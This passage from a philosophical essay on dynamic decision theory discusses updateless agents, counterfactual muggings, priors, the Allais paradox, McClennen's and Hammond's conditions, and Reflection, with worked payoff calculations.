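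The demand for calibration does have a rationale, since an objection to a theory loses some of its force if nobody who followed the theory could be in the situation described. With an infallible predictor in *Bomb\**, someone who takes Left never sees a bomb, and Demski usually counts it in a procedure's favour when a bad scenario can't arise for it. This defence is unavailable in the original Bomb, where the predictor is fallible. Lewis resisted even the general demand. He granted that a Newcomb problem can't arise for a fully rational agent with full knowledge of herself, but he thought that decision theory should also cover people who are only partly rational. Such cases matter to an adviser, who has to help the people who come to her, but less to a designer, who has no reason to build agents that are ignorant of themselves.

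Demski also argues that a single agent's decisions should not work against each other, and this argument doesn't depend on averages in the same way. He concedes that the updateless approach he defends has a disadvantage. CDT and EDT need only the decision point (and, for CDT, some causal information) to make a recommendation, while an updateless procedure also needs a prior, which the problem doesn't supply. Each observation-calibrated problem has an optimal updateless procedure, but no single procedure is optimal for all of them.

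## From which beliefs should a plan be judged?

Son of CDT depends on when an agent got access to its code, whereas a rule that follows the initially best plan depends on the beliefs used to rank the plans. Anyone who finds 7 am arbitrary can also ask why the plans should be ranked by those beliefs. Meacham considers several candidates.

The most literal option is to judge a plan by the first credences the agent ever had. Meacham finds this uncomfortable, because deferring to an agent's first credences seems as arbitrary as deferring to her last. An infant's beliefs about predictors are a poor guide to a choice she will face as an adult. Two agents with the same evidence and desires today might also have to act differently because one of them started life with an unusual belief.

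Meacham's second formula averages over what the agent now thinks her first credences may have been. This helps if she has forgotten them, but it doesn't make them less arbitrary, and an estimate of them has no more authority than they had.

Meacham prefers ur-priors, the credences an agent ought to have if she had no evidence. Objective Bayesians think everyone has the same ur-prior, while subjective Bayesians allow ur-priors to vary between people. The philosopher Dennis Whitcomb suggested a related option to him, the initial credences of an ideal subject in the agent's situation. Meacham compares this to an ideal observer theory in ethics, which judges acts by whether a flawless observer would approve of them.

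If a predictor acted before an agent was born, she could not have settled on a policy in time to influence it. Meacham's rule still applies to her, because it doesn't rely on plans she has made, and an ur-prior doesn't have to be a set of beliefs anyone has ever held. But an agent who follows an ur-prior is deferring to a standard of reasonable belief, not to her own earlier decision as she would be if she kept a resolution, so she needs a reason to rank that standard above what she now knows. Meacham's reason is that the rule gives good verdicts, which is less persuasive if the verdicts change with the ur-prior.

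### One mugging, two priors

They do change in the counterfactual mugging. Suppose that there are two kinds of predictor, and both ask for $100 in the same words after tails. After heads, a rewarder gives $10,000 to anyone who would have paid on tails, while a punisher takes $10,000 from the same people. Let *r* be the prior probability that the agent will meet a rewarder. If the predictors are reliable and she treats her policy as evidence about their predictions, the plan of paying on tails is worth

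½ × (−100) + ½ × [*r* × 10,000 − (1 − *r*) × 10,000] = 10,000*r* − 5,050

Refusing is worth $0, so she should pay only if *r* is above 0.505. With a prior of 0.9, paying is worth $3,950, so she pays; with a prior of 0.4, it is worth −$1,050, so she refuses. Neither prior is clearly unreasonable for someone with no experience of such predictors. Once the coin has landed tails, nobody will reward or punish her, so two agents with these priors can agree about everything that may still happen to them but have to act differently.

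Under the second cohesive formula, the disagreement becomes a question about which prior the agent started with. If her credence that she started with the more trusting prior is *c*, paying is worth 3,950*c* − 1,050(1 − *c*), which is positive when *c* is above 0.21. An old diary could therefore settle whether she should pay, even if it contained no information about coins or predictors.

If she could tell the two kinds of predictor apart before choosing, she would do best under either prior to pay only the rewarders. Abram Demski's *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* describes a case in which such evidence doesn't help. The agent's prior gives her a 50 per cent chance of being in Lizard World instead of on Earth. The lizards value updating for its own sake and richly reward anyone whose policy is to refuse counterfactual muggings. If the reward is large enough, an updateless agent refuses even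 when she can see that she is on Earth.

Lizard World can change the decision even if it is unlikely. If the reward is $10 million and the prior chance of Lizard World is one in a thousand, refusing is worth 0.001 × 10,000,000 = $10,000, while paying is worth 0.999 × 4,950, or about $4,945. If the chance is one in a million, refusing is worth only $10, so she should pay. Demski concludes that the usual claim that updateless decision theory (UDT) pays the mugger contains a large hidden assumption that nothing else in the prior interferes. A learner who doesn't yet know what world it is in needs a broad prior, which will give some probability to many strange worlds.

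### Possibilities the agent had not thought of

A prior can also leave out an important possibility. Someone playing a board game may be unaware of a rule until another player invokes it, which is different from being unsure whether the rule exists. *Open-minded updatelessness*, a proposal from 2023, considers what an updateless agent should do when she thinks of a possibility her prior left out. A closed-minded agent keeps to her original plan. This makes her consistent over time, but her plan may become impossible to follow, for example if a rule she didn't know about forbids the move she had planned.

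An open-minded agent works out what prior she should have had at the start, given everything she can now conceive of. She then follows the plan that is best by that prior among those consistent with her past actions. This differs from conditionalization because she adds the new possibility without counting what she has seen as evidence for it. One of the proposal's authors later explained, in a comment on *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT*, that the agent may also revise her prior after reflecting on the principles for setting priors.

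The proposal's main example is Chicken, a game in which two drivers head towards each other and each can swerve or dare the other to. Suppose that a driver who dares while the other swerves gets 1 and the one who swerves gets −1. Both get 0 if both swerve and −10 if they crash. A predictor moves first, having foreseen what Alice will do in reply. A normal predictor swerves if Alice would dare whatever it did, and dares if she would back down, while a "crazy" predictor always dares. If *p* is the prior probability of a crazy predictor, her policies are worth:

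- Dare whatever happens: (1 − *p*) × 1 + *p* × (−10) = 1 − 11*p*
- Swerve if the predictor dares: −1

Daring is better if *p* is below 2/11, or about 18 per cent. Alice has never thought of crazy predictors, so she plans to dare. She then sees the predictor dare, and it occurs to her that it might be crazy. If she decides that she should have given this a probability of one quarter, daring was worth only −1.75, so she swerves. If she decides on one tenth, her original policy still looks best and she dares, even though she can work out that she is about to crash, because a normal predictor would have foreseen that she would dare and swerved. She dares anyway because open-mindedness corrects her prior without making her update on what she saw the predictor do.

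It also gives other drivers a way to exploit her. A normal predictor will dare if it knows that doing so will make Alice think of crazy predictors and swerve. She then gets −1, whereas a closed-minded Alice would have got 1. The proposal includes a variant in which the agent does not revise its policy if doing so would make it exploitable. In this example, that agent always dares, which is worth −1.75 by Alice's revised prior, compared with −1 for the exploitable version. The proposal therefore favors the exploitable version.

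In the discussion that followed, the person who first described commitment races, in which agents hurry to commit themselves before their rivals do, objected that the proposal only moves the race rather than ending it. An agent could make a threat to make Alice aware of such threats, knowing that she would then give in because of her revised prior. The authors replied that Alice would have wanted to swerve if she had been aware of crazy predictors from the start, so others can only make her aware of things she would have wanted to know.

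This reply is good if her revised prior gives the new possibility the weight it deserves. If she weighted every possibility equally, anyone could raise *p* from zero to one half by getting her to think of a crazy predictor. The proposal deliberately leaves open how to choose the weights. A popular rule called reverse Bayesianism keeps the ratios between old possibilities fixed. For example, if Alice gave her only two hypotheses probabilities of 2/3 and 1/3 and now gives 1/4 to a new one, the old two fall to 1/2 and 1/4. But the rule does not determine how much probability the new possibility should get, and some philosophers argue that thinking of a new possibility can also change the ratios between the old ones.

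### Updating on some facts only

Partial updatelessness lets an agent update on some facts, but not others, before she ranks her plans. If she updates on being on Earth but not on how the coin landed, Lizard World no longer affects her ranking, so paying is worth $4,950 again and she pays. With three facts, there are eight combinations she could update on, from all of them to none. Some combinations can't be ranked as more or less updateless than each other, since one agent may update on the coin but not on the planet while another does the opposite.

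Demski argues for some updating by imagining that the mugging repeats every week without end. Each week the predictor asks for another $100, still based on the original coin toss. If the coin had landed heads, the predictor would have brought $10,000 every week instead. If every dollar counts equally, paying forever is as good a plan as paying once, so an updateless agent never stops. After a hundred weeks she has paid $10,000 for the sake of a world where the coin landed heads, though she has known since the first week that it landed tails. Demski suspects that many people who would happily pay in the first week would feel foolish by then.

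Demski considers a requirement he calls eventual learning, under which an agent may lag behind her evidence but must eventually update on each fact. She would pay for a while and then stop. Her lag must be long enough that she keeps paying in a series of muggings that each use a fresh coin, because an agent who updates at once never pays. Demski uses the requirement to show that updateless agents can fail to learn, although they must learn what problem they face before they can solve it. He does not claim that rationality demands eventual learning.

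Demski imagines a critic who argues that an updateless agent departs from the best play in her actual situation only when her prior gives her a good reason. The critic adds that an agent who abandons that reason is no longer consistent over time and has a motive to make herself updateless again. Demski answers that a reason that seems good given the prior may not be good. The theorems that Demski and colleagues sketched the following year don't remove this worry, because they concern whether an agent approves of its own rule when judging by its own prior, and an agent with a foolish prior can approve of foolish policies.

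Demski also imagines engineers who want an AI to act on humanity's prior and have narrowed it down to two candidates, which the AI is better placed than they are to tell apart. They would surely want it to find out which candidate is right and use that one, rather than hedge between them forever. He thinks people are in the same position with themselves, since they are still working out which prior they endorse. This is a persuasive case for updating on which prior is correct, but it doesn't show that anyone should update on the coin.

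He also explores having a prior's hypotheses bargain over how much weight each one gets. The two outcomes of a fair coin might then get unequal weights, and a world that demanded too much, as the lizards do, might get very little weight. Demski calls this sketch hand-wavy, and it has trouble with a single mugging, where the tails branch only loses by paying and so has no reason to bargain.

### Traps and failures to coordinate

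Martín Soto argues that no choice of facts to update on will be best for every prior. If an agent lets her actions depend on a fact, she can respond to it better, but others may be able to exploit that dependence. She can't avoid this tradeoff by learning everything first and then deciding which facts to use. Others can exploit that decision if it depends on what she has learned, and otherwise she is still relying on her prior.

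This can go wrong for two updateless drivers who, before thinking much about each other, are each 95 per cent sure that the other will back down. With the payoffs above, committing to dare is worth 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × (−10) = 0.45, while swerving is worth 0.95 × 0 + 0.05 × (−1) = −0.05. Each also worries that further thought would reveal something the other could exploit, so both commit at once and crash. Soto calls such a prior trapped because it discourages the thinking that would correct it. He is mainly concerned with powerful AI systems that might commit early, and he doubts that they would all start from priors that lead to compatible policies.

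Defenders reply that updateless agents have no reason to avoid information. They can learn whatever they like and respond as the best plan requires, which may mean updating. Soto accepts this description but denies that it solves the problem, because the agent still has to choose the plan using her prior, before she knows which responses would serve her well.

A more constructive reply is that an agent can make bullying unprofitable. If one driver has committed to dare, the other can dare with a probability of just over 1/11, or about 9 per cent, instead of always swerving. The committed driver then expects less than the 0 he would have got if both had swerved. If he has committed anyway, her own expectation also falls, from −1 to about −1.8. Her policy deters him only if he foresees it, and he may have made his own commitment to punish drivers who resist. Soto allows that many real agents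 may have priors that let them coordinate easily, but argues that this depends on the priors they happen to have and that updatelessness doesn't guarantee it.

### Ignorance of mathematics

Whichever prior is used to judge a plan, a further question arises when the uncertain fact is mathematical. Wei Dai's *A Problem About Bargaining and Logical Uncertainty* describes an agent that wakes up caring only about paperclips. A predictor tells it that the millionth digit of pi is odd. Because of this, the predictor has made a universe that can produce either 10¹⁰ paperclips or 10²⁰ staples, and put the agent in charge. If the digit had been even, the predictor would have made a universe that could produce either 10²⁰ paperclips or 10¹⁰ staples, and put an agent that cares only about staples in charge. The paperclip agent checks the digit and finds that it is odd.

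The staples agent now asks for control. It argues that before either of them knew the digit, both would have agreed that whichever was put in charge would hand over to the other. If the digit is as likely to be odd as even, the agreement is worth ½ × 10²⁰ paperclips, ten billion times the ½ × 10¹⁰ that keeping control is worth. But the paperclip agent knows that the digit is odd, and it gets no paperclips if it hands over control. Wei Dai adds that if the paperclip agent had heard about the set-up before it could calculate the digit, rewriting itself to accept the deal would have seemed right.

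Ur-priors and ideal subjects don't straightforwardly give the same answer. In standard probability theory, every logical truth has probability 1, and an ideal subject would presumably know the digits of pi. From that standpoint, the digit is certain, the even universe has no weight, and the agent should keep control. The deal looks good only if the prior leaves some mathematical truths uncertain, and having no evidence about the world doesn't determine how much mathematics should be uncertain. If the ideal subject shares the agent's limited ability to calculate, the answer depends on when in the calculation that subject forms its opinion.

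*Should logical probabilities be updateless too?* turns Wei Dai's case into a counterfactual mugging in which the digit replaces the coin. Someone who writes a decision algorithm while thinking the digit equally likely to come out either way would probably want the algorithm to pay later, even after it sees a proof of how the digit came out. A contributor to the same discussion concluded that the programmer would have to build in a prior over mathematical statements, which would encode the programmer's own "arbitrary 'logical degrees of caring'". This prior would specify how much the agent should care about impossible worlds in which arithmetic comes out differently.

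One proposal is that an agent should update on everything it calculates but not on what it observes. Such an agent pays when the mugger tosses a coin but refuses when the mugger uses a digit of pi, and it never has a reason to avoid thinking. The rationale is that a coin could really have landed the other way, whereas a digit of pi has only one possible value, and people are unsure of it only because they haven't worked it out.

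Soto objects that philosophers have long disputed whether facts divide cleanly into those known by reasoning and those known by observation. The more practical problem is that an agent can predict much of what a rival will do by reasoning alone. If the agent must update on those predictions, a rival that has already committed itself can still exploit it. The agent's designer would have to accept that loss or choose a prior that is ignorant of some mathematics and specify which mathematics.

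## Must preferences over plans survive as the plan unfolds?

People also abandon plans when there is no predictor and nobody disputes the probabilities. Economists have studied such cases since 1955, when Robert Strotz examined people whose impatience leads them to revise their plans.

Suppose that a person values a payment of A dollars, due in D days, at A/(1 + D). Economists call this hyperbolic discounting. If she can have $100 today or $110 tomorrow, she compares:

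- $100 today: 100/1 = 100
- $110 tomorrow: 110/2 = 55

She takes the $100. If both payments are 30 days further off, her preference is the other way round:

- $100 in 30 days: 100/31 = 3.23
- $110 in 31 days: 110/32 = 3.44

She now plans to wait for the $110. Nine days before the $100 is due, both payments are worth 10 to her, and after that she prefers the $100. She applies the same formula every day, but it measures delay from the present, so her ranking of the two payments changes as their dates approach. If she took off a fixed percentage for each day of waiting, the ratio between the values of two payments a day apart would be the same however far off they were, and her preference would never reverse.

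Her reversal can cost her money. Today she would pay up to 21 cents to make sure she waits for the $110. When the $100 falls due, she would give up to $45 of it to avoid waiting. If she doesn't foresee the reversal, she may pay both times.

Strotz recommended consistent planning, which means choosing "the best plan among those that [s]he will actually follow" (quoted in Siniscalchi 2010, *Dynamic Choice under Ambiguity*). Ulysses makes this kind of sophisticated choice when he has himself tied to the mast. Strotz also described a person over time as an infinity of individuals, and economists often model consistent planning as a game between a person's successive selves.

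Meacham blames the discounter's trouble on her changing desires. That explanation is less convincing in the next case, where the agent values each sum of money the same throughout.

### The Allais choices as a tree

The French economist Maurice Allais published a pair of choices in 1953 that many people make in a way expected utility theory forbids. In a version with 100 numbered balls, one of which will determine the prize, the options are:

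| Option | Ball 1 | Balls 2–11 | Balls 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| B | Nothing | $5 million | $1 million |
| C | $1 million | $1 million | Nothing |
| D | Nothing | $5 million | Nothing |

Most people prefer the certain million in A to the gamble in B, but prefer D to C. No utility function fits both preferences. The expected utility of A minus that of B is

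0.11 × u($1 million) − 0.10 × u($5 million) − 0.01 × u(nothing)

and the difference between C and D is exactly the same, because balls 12–100 cancel out in both comparisons. The preferences therefore violate the independence axiom. If someone prefers one gamble to another, this axiom requires her to keep that preference when both are mixed, in the same proportions, with a third gamble.

To turn the choice between A and B into a decision tree, suppose someone draws the ball and tells the agent only whether its number is above 11. If it is, she gets $1 million. If not, she can take $1 million or accept a gamble that pays $5 million on balls 2–11 and nothing on ball 1. Planning to take the million amounts to choosing A, and planning to gamble amounts to choosing B. She prefers A, so she plans to take the million.

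Siniscalchi describes her with rank-dependent utility, a theory that resembles Buchak's. The agent starts from the worst outcome and weights each improvement by the square of her chance of doing at least that well. Suppose nothing is worth 0 to her, $1 million is worth 1 and $5 million is worth 2. Before the draw, her plans are worth:

- Take the million: 1
- Gamble: 0.99² × 1 + 0.10² × 1 = 0.9901

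After she hears that the number is low, her options are worth:

- Take the million: 1
- Gamble: (10/11)² × 2 = 1.65

She gambles, although she planned not to and the news was one of the two possibilities she had planned for.

On a different theory, she might take the million at this point, but she would then break another plan. If balls 12–100 paid nothing, she would be choosing between C and D and would plan to gamble. After drawing a low number, she would have the same two options as before. If she treats identical choices alike, she must abandon her plan in one tree or the other.

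Faria (2016), in *Time, Hope, and Independence*, explains how a trader can exploit someone whose preferences reverse like this. Suppose the agent starts with a ticket that commits her to gambling after a low number. She pays a small fee to exchange it for the plan of taking the million, and if a low number comes up, she pays again to change back. She ends with what the original ticket would have paid, minus two fees if the number is low and one otherwise.

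The trick works only if she doesn't foresee the second exchange. A consistent planner foresees it and refuses the first, but she can still lose money. In Siniscalchi's tree she can also commit, before the draw, to receiving $900,000 after a low number and $1 million otherwise. Planning to take the million would give her $100,000 more after a low number and the same amount otherwise. But she knows that if she keeps the choice open, she will later take the gamble, and that plan is worth only 0.990. If $900,000 is worth 0.97 to her, committing is worth 0.97 + 0.89² × 0.03 = 0.994, so she commits and accepts the smaller payment.

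### From three conditions to independence

McClennen identified three conditions on choice in trees that together imply the independence axiom. In Faria's account of them, they concern which plans are acceptable to the agent by her own standards:

- **Dynamic consistency.** At any choice point that an initially acceptable plan can lead to, a way of continuing is acceptable exactly when it is the rest of a plan that was acceptable at the start.
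- **Separability.** A way of continuing from a choice point is acceptable exactly when it would be acceptable if the tree began there. What might have happened elsewhere in the tree is irrelevant.
- **Plan reduction.** A plan is acceptable exactly when the probabilities it gives to the final outcomes are acceptable, compared with those that the other plans offer. Choosing a whole plan at once is therefore equivalent to choosing step by step.

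None of these conditions follows from the other two. We can see how they lead to independence by comparing two trees of the kind used in *Betweenness Satisfying Preferences and Dynamic Choice* (Gul and Lantto 1990). In the short tree, the agent chooses between gambles *g*₁ and *g*₂. In the long tree, a chance event comes first. With probability 1 − *p* she gets a gamble *g*₃, and otherwise she then chooses between *g*₁ and *g*₂. Suppose she chooses *g*₁ in the short tree.

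1. By separability, she also chooses *g*₁ if she gets to choose in the long tree.
2. By dynamic consistency, the plan of choosing *g*₁ was already acceptable at the start of the long tree.
3. By plan reduction, she then prefers a lottery that gives *g*₁ with probability *p* and *g*₃ otherwise to one that gives *g*₂ with probability *p* and *g*₃ otherwise.

Independence requires this. In the Allais case, *p* is 0.11, and *g*₃ is either a certain million or nothing. Someone who keeps the usual preferences has to give up at least one of the conditions.

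The economist Peter Hammond published a stronger argument in 1988 that doesn't begin by assuming the agent has preferences. *Consequentialist Decision Theory and Utilitarian Ethics* (Hammond 1992) restates it in terms of a norm that recommends acts at every choice point. The norm must satisfy three axioms. It must cover every logically possible finite decision tree. It must recommend the same acts at a choice point whether one considers the whole tree or only the part that remains. And if two trees make the same probability distributions over consequences available, it must select the same distributions in both. Hammond calls this last axiom consequentialism.

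Hammond uses these axioms to derive a complete and transitive preference ordering that satisfies independence. To get expected utility, he must also assume that behaviour is continuous as probabilities change. Without this assumption, someone could rank options by their chance of the best outcome and use the chance of the second-best only to break ties. Her preferences would satisfy independence, but no utility function would represent them.

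McClennen's chapter on this argument, *Consequentialist constructions* (1990), finds that Hammond's consequentialist principle commits him to plan reduction. Hammond's axiom about the remaining part of a tree serves as his separability condition, and he regards it as almost a tautology. Someone at a choice point faces only the rest of the tree, so an earlier recommendation to do something else does not bind her. If she thinks keeping an old resolution matters, Hammond would count keeping or breaking it among the consequences.

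### Which condition should go?

Machina (1989), in *Dynamic Consistency and Non-expected Utility Models of Choice under Uncertainty*, rejects separability. He argues that for someone with the usual Allais preferences, a risk that didn't materialize is gone "in the sense of having been consumed" (quoted in Gul and Lantto), but not in the sense of being irrelevant. After a low number, she should still evaluate her options as parts of the original gamble, including the 89 per cent chance of a million she has now lost. Taking the million still completes A, which she prefers to B, so she takes it and a trader gains nothing from her.

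Machina illustrates this with a mother who has one treat and two children. She thinks tossing a coin is fairer, so she prefers a toss to giving either child the treat outright. But once the coin favours Abigail, the mother gives her the treat and doesn't toss again. The other child has had his chance, and it seems reasonable for this to affect what the mother does now. Gul and Lantto reply that such examples depend on fairness in dividing something that can't be shared, and that we may learn little from them about how one person should handle risk.

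Hammond can accept the mother's choice because he lets the description of a consequence include any relevant feature of the past. "Abigail gets the treat after a fair toss" is then a different consequence from "Abigail gets the treat". Similarly, winning nothing after passing up a guaranteed million may be worse than winning nothing when there was no such offer. If so, B and D no longer contain the same bad outcome, and the Allais preferences needn't violate independence.

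Hammond admits some of this defence's drawbacks. If anything can count as a consequence, consequentialism is a tautology until someone says which consequences matter. His argument also needs a norm that covers a very wide range of decision trees. If a consequence includes the fact that a guaranteed million was available, it can't sensibly occur in a tree without that offer. Excluding trees that combine the two may remove some that the proof needs. Faria objects that certainty and hope belong to a gamble as a whole, so attaching them to its separate outcomes misdescribes what the person cares about.

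Machina's position has its own difficulty, because an agent who keeps counting risks she has already borne must know where her decision tree began. If the draw of the ball still matters, it is hard to see why a lottery she lost ten years ago shouldn't. Two people with the same options and beliefs today could have to choose differently because of old gambles, which is easier to accept in the mother's case than in an investor's.

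Gul and Lantto look for a weaker condition than full separability. Suppose an agent reaches a choice point where all her options were available at the start, and one of them was optimal then. They require that option to still be optimal, because she has gained no new options and lost none that she preferred to it. They prove that, given dynamic consistency and some standard assumptions, this requirement is equivalent to betweenness, the property that anyone indifferent between two lotteries is also indifferent between either of them and any mixture of the two.

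Betweenness allows many of the choices that expected utility forbids, including the usual Allais choices, but it rules out the agent who squares probabilities. She is indifferent between a certain prize worth 0.5 and an even chance of a prize worth 2 or nothing, since 0.5² × 2 = 0.5. An even mixture of the two gives her at least 0.5 with probability 0.75 and a further 1.5 with probability 0.25, so she values it at only 0.75² × 0.5 + 0.25² × 1.5 = 0.375.

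McClennen also gives up separability, but for a different reason. His resolute chooser takes the million because she planned to, and she might well gamble if she had started with the same choice. Machina's agent doesn't need to commit to a plan, because the risks she has already borne still affect her preferences.

Defenders of sophisticated choice keep separability. Siniscalchi holds that a sophisticated chooser violates dynamic consistency, because she prefers the plan of taking the million to the plan of gambling, but later gambles. Faria argues that working backwards through a tree guarantees dynamic consistency, since the agent never adopts a plan she will later abandon. They disagree about whether a plan she expects to abandon was ever acceptable to her. If it wasn't, she violates plan reduction, because she would choose differently if she could fix the whole plan at once. In either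 case, she would prefer to have fewer options later.

Siniscalchi argues that we can observe an agent's foresight without treating her as several selves. Suppose she prefers a decision tree that allows only the million after a low number to one that allows only the gamble. If she is also indifferent between the tree that allows only the gamble and one that allows both, she must expect to choose the gamble when both are available. Her preferences between whole trees then explain why she might refuse free information if refusing it also limits what she can do later.

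Faria would sometimes reject plan reduction directly. She defends a model by David Kreps and Evan Porteus in which people care about when they learn an outcome. Someone might prefer to find out later, for example, so that she can keep hoping. Two plans with the same final probabilities can then differ in value, even though the agent works backwards and carries out her plan. Faria finds this reasonable for someone deciding for herself, but less so for an official deciding for others.

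### Sets of probabilities

The same conflict arises for an agent who represents her uncertainty by a set of probabilities, and ranks each plan by its lowest expected value over the set. Siniscalchi adapts an example from Daniel Ellsberg. An urn holds 90 balls, of which 30 are amber and the other 60 are blue or green in unknown proportions. After a draw, the agent wins $1 if the ball is green. If it isn't, she may bet $1 on amber or blue. Before the draw, her plans are worth:

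- Bet on blue: she wins on blue or green, so exactly 2/3
- Bet on amber: she wins on amber or green, so at least 1/3

She plans to bet on blue. But when she hears that the ball isn't green, the chance of blue could be anything from 0 to 2/3, while the chance of amber is at least 1/3, so she bets on amber instead. In the original plan, the uncertainties about blue and green cancelled out. The announcement ruled out green, so nothing offset the uncertainty about blue.

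A sophisticated agent would foresee this. Suppose she could instead take a bet that pays $0.50 on amber or blue and $1 on green, which has an expected value of at least $0.50. She would choose that bet over the tree, where she expects to end up with a worst-case expected value of $1/3. The tree also contains a plan worth $2/3, but she can't trust herself to follow it.

Grünwald and Halpern (2014), in *Making Decisions Using Sets of Probabilities*, give an example in which any observation leads an agent to abandon the plan she preferred beforehand. She has to predict whether Y is 0 or 1 and loses 1 if she is wrong. She knows that Y is 1 with probability 2/3, but not how Y is related to another quantity, X, which she will see before she predicts. Her best plan is to predict 1 whatever X turns out to be, with an expected loss of 1/3. But once she has seen either value of X, the probability that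 Y is 1 could be anything from 0 to 1. To protect herself against the worst case, she tosses a fair coin, which raises her expected loss to 1/2.

Grünwald and Halpern explain why the agent changes her mind by imagining a bookie who picks the worst probability distribution for her. If he has to pick before anyone sees X, she should keep predicting 1, even after seeing it. If he can wait until he has seen X, she should plan from the start to toss the coin. She has no reason to change her mind in either game, so the apparent inconsistency comes from guarding against the first bookie when she plans and the second when she acts. The diagnosis is helpful, but most people don't face a bookie, and the set of probabilities doesn't determine which one they should imagine.

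In 2003, the economists Larry Epstein and Martin Schneider proposed a repair that restricts the set itself, a restriction they call rectangularity. Suppose the agent builds a distribution by taking the probabilities of the possible observations from one distribution in her set, and the probabilities given each observation from any distribution in the set, possibly a different one for each observation. The set is rectangular if it already contains every distribution she can build this way.

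Suppose, for instance, that X is a fair coin toss. One distribution gives Y = 1 probability 1/3 whichever way the coin lands, and another gives it probability 2/3. A rectangular set containing both must also contain a distribution that gives Y = 1 probability 1/3 after heads and 2/3 after tails, and another with these probabilities reversed. Grünwald and Halpern prove that if the set is rectangular and every distribution in it gives each observation positive probability, a rule is optimal in advance exactly when it is optimal afterwards.

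The repair can require an agent to give up knowledge. In the prediction problem, the smallest rectangular set that contains her set of distributions is the set of all distributions, so she no longer knows that Y is 1 with probability 2/3. She tosses a coin both before and after seeing X, and is consistent because she now expects the worse result from the start.

In the urn example, she would have to combine a 2/3 chance that the ball is green with a 1/3 chance that it is amber if it isn't green, which gives amber a probability of only 1/9. She would also have to allow amber a probability of 1, although she knows that 30 of the 90 balls are amber. If the announcement told her only whether the ball was amber, however, her original set would already be rectangular. The repair therefore has the odd result that her beliefs about the urn depend on what she is going to be told.

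### When no relevant news arrives

An agent who maximizes expected utility with one set of credences has none of these problems in ordinary trees. They can return when a predictor is involved, even if she learns nothing relevant between choices. In Hammond's trees, each chance event has a fixed probability, whereas the probability that a predictor has filled a box can depend on what the agent will choose.

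An example is Schwarz's Newcomb Insurance with a coin, where the agent chooses her boxes, or tosses for them, before betting on the predictor's accuracy. The predictor can't foresee how the coin lands, so the plans that use it have these average payoffs:

| Plan | Predictor expected one box | Predictor expected two boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Toss, bet "accurate" | $75 | −$25 |
| Toss, bet "inaccurate" | $125 | $25 |

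The agent can't settle on a plan that specifies how many boxes to take. If she were sure of taking one box, she would conclude that the $100 was there and prefer to take both and bet "inaccurate", for $175. If she were sure of taking both, she would conclude that the box was empty and prefer to take one and bet "inaccurate", for $75. If she plans to toss the coin and bet "inaccurate", both predictions are equally likely and the plan pays $75 on average. No other plan then looks better to her.

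Whether she can carry out this plan depends on the form of CDT. Permissive CDT, as Schwarz calls it, allows any option that still maximizes expected utility once she has chosen it, so she may toss the coin and bet "inaccurate". Best-equilibrium CDT, the version Schwarz prefers, allows only the most valuable of those options, so she takes one box and bets "accurate" instead, for $125.

Nothing she learns explains the difference. In *Dynamic Causal Decision Theory*, Schwarz points out that she controls only one of the two choices at a time, though they are easily treated as one because her beliefs about the world and her desires can stay the same between them. He also proves that, except in unusual cases where she is unsure how she would break later ties, best-equilibrium CDT departs from a choosable plan only when controlling every act at once is a sign that the predictor has given her worse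 options.

Another of Schwarz's cases, Two Buttons, has an agent abandon a plan halfway through. She can press one button and then a second. A predictor whom she is certain is right has set the payoffs:

| What she does | Predictor expected only the first | Predictor expected anything else |
|---|---|---|
| Press both | $12 | $10 |
| Press only the first | $12 | $0 |
| Press only the second | $12 | $0 |
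| Press neither | $15 | $0 |

Pressing both is the only plan she can settle on. If she settled on pressing only the first, for instance, she would expect $12 and wish she had pressed neither, for $15. But once she has pressed the first button, she can no longer press neither. Stopping is now as stable as pressing the second, and brings $12 instead of $10, so best-equilibrium CDT requires her to stop. Permissive CDT still permits her to finish the plan.

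Permissive CDT seemed to escape these problems until the philosopher Dmitri Gallow described a harder case in a comment on Schwarz's post. An agent picks one of three boxes, A, B or C, and may then pay $60 to exchange it for the next one, with A following C. A predictor who is certain to be right has left the box she will end up with empty, put $100 in the one after it and put a bill for $100 in the remaining one. Suppose she first picks A, and let *x* be her credence that she will keep it:

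- Keep A: *x* × 0 + (1 − *x*) × (−100) = 100*x* − 100
- Exchange it for B: *x* × 100 + (1 − *x*) × 0 − 60 = 100*x* − 60

Exchanging leaves her $40 better off whatever *x* is, so according to CDT she should pay. The predictor foresees the exchange, so B is empty and she ends up $60 poorer. If the predictor had expected an agent to keep A, that agent would have found A empty but lost nothing. If she could choose a whole plan at the start, she would never choose one that involves paying, because picking B immediately is always $60 better than picking A and exchanging it for B.

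Schwarz replied that the agent can't rationally settle on any of these plans without a randomizing device. With one, she can plan to let it pick a box and then keep that box. She should keep it as long as she doesn't know which box the device picked. If she finds out, and the predictor could foresee the result, she should pay to exchange it. Schwarz classes this discovery as new information, which would put the case outside the conditions he had set. He still finds it worrying that she would pay to exchange the box whichever one she learned it was, yet prefers to keep it until she learns.

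## Do a person's other moments have more authority than other people?

The agent in Gallow's case would pay to exchange her box as soon as she learned which one she had, whichever it was. It is tempting to think that someone who can foresee her later view like this should adopt it now. Two principles about belief give a person's other moments authority of this kind. Conditionalization, the standard rule for updating on evidence, links her present credences to her past ones. The philosopher Bas van Fraassen proposed the second principle, Reflection, in 1984. It links her present credences to the ones she expects to have:

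Cr₀(H given that Cr₁(H) = n) = n

Here Cr₀ is her credence now and Cr₁ is her credence at a later time. If she is sure that tomorrow she will be 80 per cent confident of rain, she should be 80 per cent confident today.

Brian Hedden's *Time-Slice Rationality* (2015) rejects both principles but gives an example of what is right about Reflection. An envelope on a patient's desk holds her blood test results, and she knows she will be optimistic about her health once she reads them, whatever they are. Surely she should be optimistic already. Conditionalization explains why. Suppose there are two possible results, which she thinks equally likely. One would make her 90 per cent confident that she is well, and the other would make her 70 per cent confident. Her present credence must then be 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.8.

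### Betting against a planned change of mind

The best-known argument for the two principles is that a bookie can inflict a sure loss on anyone who violates them. David Lewis devised the argument for conditionalization, and van Fraassen adapted it to Reflection. In Hedden's version, an agent has a credence of 0.5 in E and 0.75 in H given E, but if she learns E, her credence in H will be only 0.65. A bookie who knows this offers her bets 1 and 2 today, plus a cent for taking both. If she learns tomorrow that E is true, he offers her bet 3 and another cent.

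| Bet | E and H | E but not H | Not E |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, today | +$25 | −$75 | $0 |
| 2, today | +$5 | +$5 | −$5 |
| 3, after she learns E | −$35 | +$65 | No bet |
| Total | −$5 | −$5 | −$5 |

Each bet looks exactly fair to her when the bookie offers it:

- Bet 1: 0.5 × [0.75 × 25 + 0.25 × (−75)] = 0
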